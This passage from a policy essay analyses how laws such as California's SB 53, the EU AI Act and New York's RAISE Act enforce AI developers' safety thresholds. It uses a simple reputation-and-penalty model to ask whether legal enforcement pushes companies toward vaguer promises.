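These thresholds are common reference values for which models a law covers, but they are a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, developers could match a model that needs 10^26 operations today with about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. The new model would have the same abilities but fall outside California's law. The EU partly accounts for this mismatch by letting providers argue that a model above its threshold is harmless and letting the European Commission designate models below it.

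Definitions of harm have converged less. California defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. New York's legislature originally proposed thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. These figures, like OpenAI's much higher ones, don't specify how likely the harm must be before a developer has to act. No capability threshold has become standard across laws or companies.

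### What enforcement changes

In the reputation model, a developer keeps its promise if the gain from breaking it, G, is no larger than the future value of being believed. A law adds an expected penalty:

G ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] · V + p · F

Here F is the penalty and p is the probability that the developer has to pay it. In the earlier example, breaking a pause pledge was worth 10 and future trust was worth 8, so the developer broke the pledge. An expected penalty of 2 is enough to change that decision, whether the pledge uses a number, a band or a verbal threshold.

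Format can still matter by changing p, the chance of paying the penalty, because a prosecutor has to prove the breach. Suppose the penalty F is 5. If p is 80% for an exact promise and 20% for a vague one, the expected penalties are 4 and 1. The developer keeps the exact promise, since 12 is more than 10, but breaks the vague one, since 9 is less than 10.

A law that holds every developer to the same standard can also reduce G, because a company that pauses has less to fear from rivals that must pause too. A law that holds each developer only to its own commitments reduces G much less, because a rival that has promised little is still free to continue.

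### What the laws and pledges enforce

| Measure | Number it contains | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | 10^26 operations, for coverage | The developer's own text, and disclosure |
| EU AI Act, Commission powers since August 2026 | 10^25 operations, for coverage | General duties to assess and reduce risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 operations, for coverage | The developer's own text, and disclosure |
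| Illinois, audits from 2028 | None for dangerous capabilities | Outside checks, probably against the developer's own text |
| Embedded evaluators, pledged September 2026 | None | Nothing by law; they give outsiders access |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None | Nothing by law |

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework, including how they define and assess their thresholds, and to follow it. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which is directly relevant to whether a developer will admit crossing a threshold. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company required to publish a framework.

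The law lets the developer decide what its thresholds contain, so it can enforce the exceptions along with the promises. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* notes that OpenAI's framework allows weaker safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without comparable protection. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic promises only to "strive to advance" stricter measures across the industry, so the law could not hold the company to those measures.

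The EU goes further, because its duties apply regardless of what a company has written. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict or withdraw a model. Three per cent is about 11 days of revenue, and losing access to the European market would cost much more. But the Act sets no number at which a capability becomes unacceptable, so the Commission has to judge whether a developer has done enough.

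New York's law largely follows California's. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have barred the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version leaves that standard out. Illinois' audits could raise p, since an auditor may find a breach that outsiders would otherwise not learn about. But without a legal limit on capabilities, auditors would most likely check a developer against its own framework.

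Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access to its models and data. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them in September 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. METR's independent estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic suggests what they can add. Embedded evaluators can make it harder for a company to hide the crossing of a threshold, but they cannot make the company stop, and it can end a voluntary arrangement.

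The White House accord also relies on goodwill of this kind. According to elbalad.news, it involves independent evaluations of models and regular meetings on best practice, but no new binding federal rules. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure, so it works through V rather than F.

### Whether enforcement makes thresholds vaguer

If the law punishes a developer for breaking its own promises, the developer can protect itself by promising less. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* says the company will not deploy a model rated High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A prosecutor could struggle to prove that the company had broken that promise, and a lawyer would probably advise against replacing that phrase with a percentage.

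Vagueness is most valuable to a developer that expects to break its promises. One that is sure of complying faces no penalty whether its promise is vague or exact, so it could write an exact one to distinguish itself, much as Dovis and Kirpalani's committed policymaker chooses a strict rule. But honest companies also make mistakes. Anthropic overlooked a gap in its ASL-3 classifiers for eleven months, and a company that fears such accidents has a good reason for wording its promises less exactly.

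Enforcement may discourage precision, but the record so far does not show that it has. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than two months after SB 53 took effect, which fits the objection, but Karnofsky had started pushing for the change in February 2025, seven months before California's governor signed the law. Much of the vague language is even older, and Stelling and colleagues found it throughout the industry when no such law was in force. Anthropic also kept its numeric doubling threshold after the law took effect.

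A developer can also separate its legal promises from its voluntary ones. Anthropic says its policy "may serve some regulatory requirements" but is not designed to cover all of them, and it has published a separate compliance framework for California. If the wording of the legal document becomes more cautious, outsiders may find exact thresholds only in the voluntary one, which is harder to enforce.

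Regulators can respond by setting a minimum standard for the text. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks them to define measurable risk tiers. Measurable tiers would not guarantee sensible numbers, but they would let outsiders find the bad ones. *AI and biological risk* gives an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, where the company treated a fivefold improvement over unaided participants as the danger line. The unaided group had scored 25%, which put the line at 125%, so the scale evidently went above 100%. Readers could spot this puzzle only because Anthropic had published the figures.

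A stricter remedy is to take the decision away from the developer. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes a halt when an independent body finds that a model's time horizon on METR's tests has passed two months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that a model completes in half of its attempts. This threshold would be exact and the same for every company, but nobody can yet measure a time horizon that long. Ajeya Cotra noted in her forecasts for 2026 that METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour horizon accurately.
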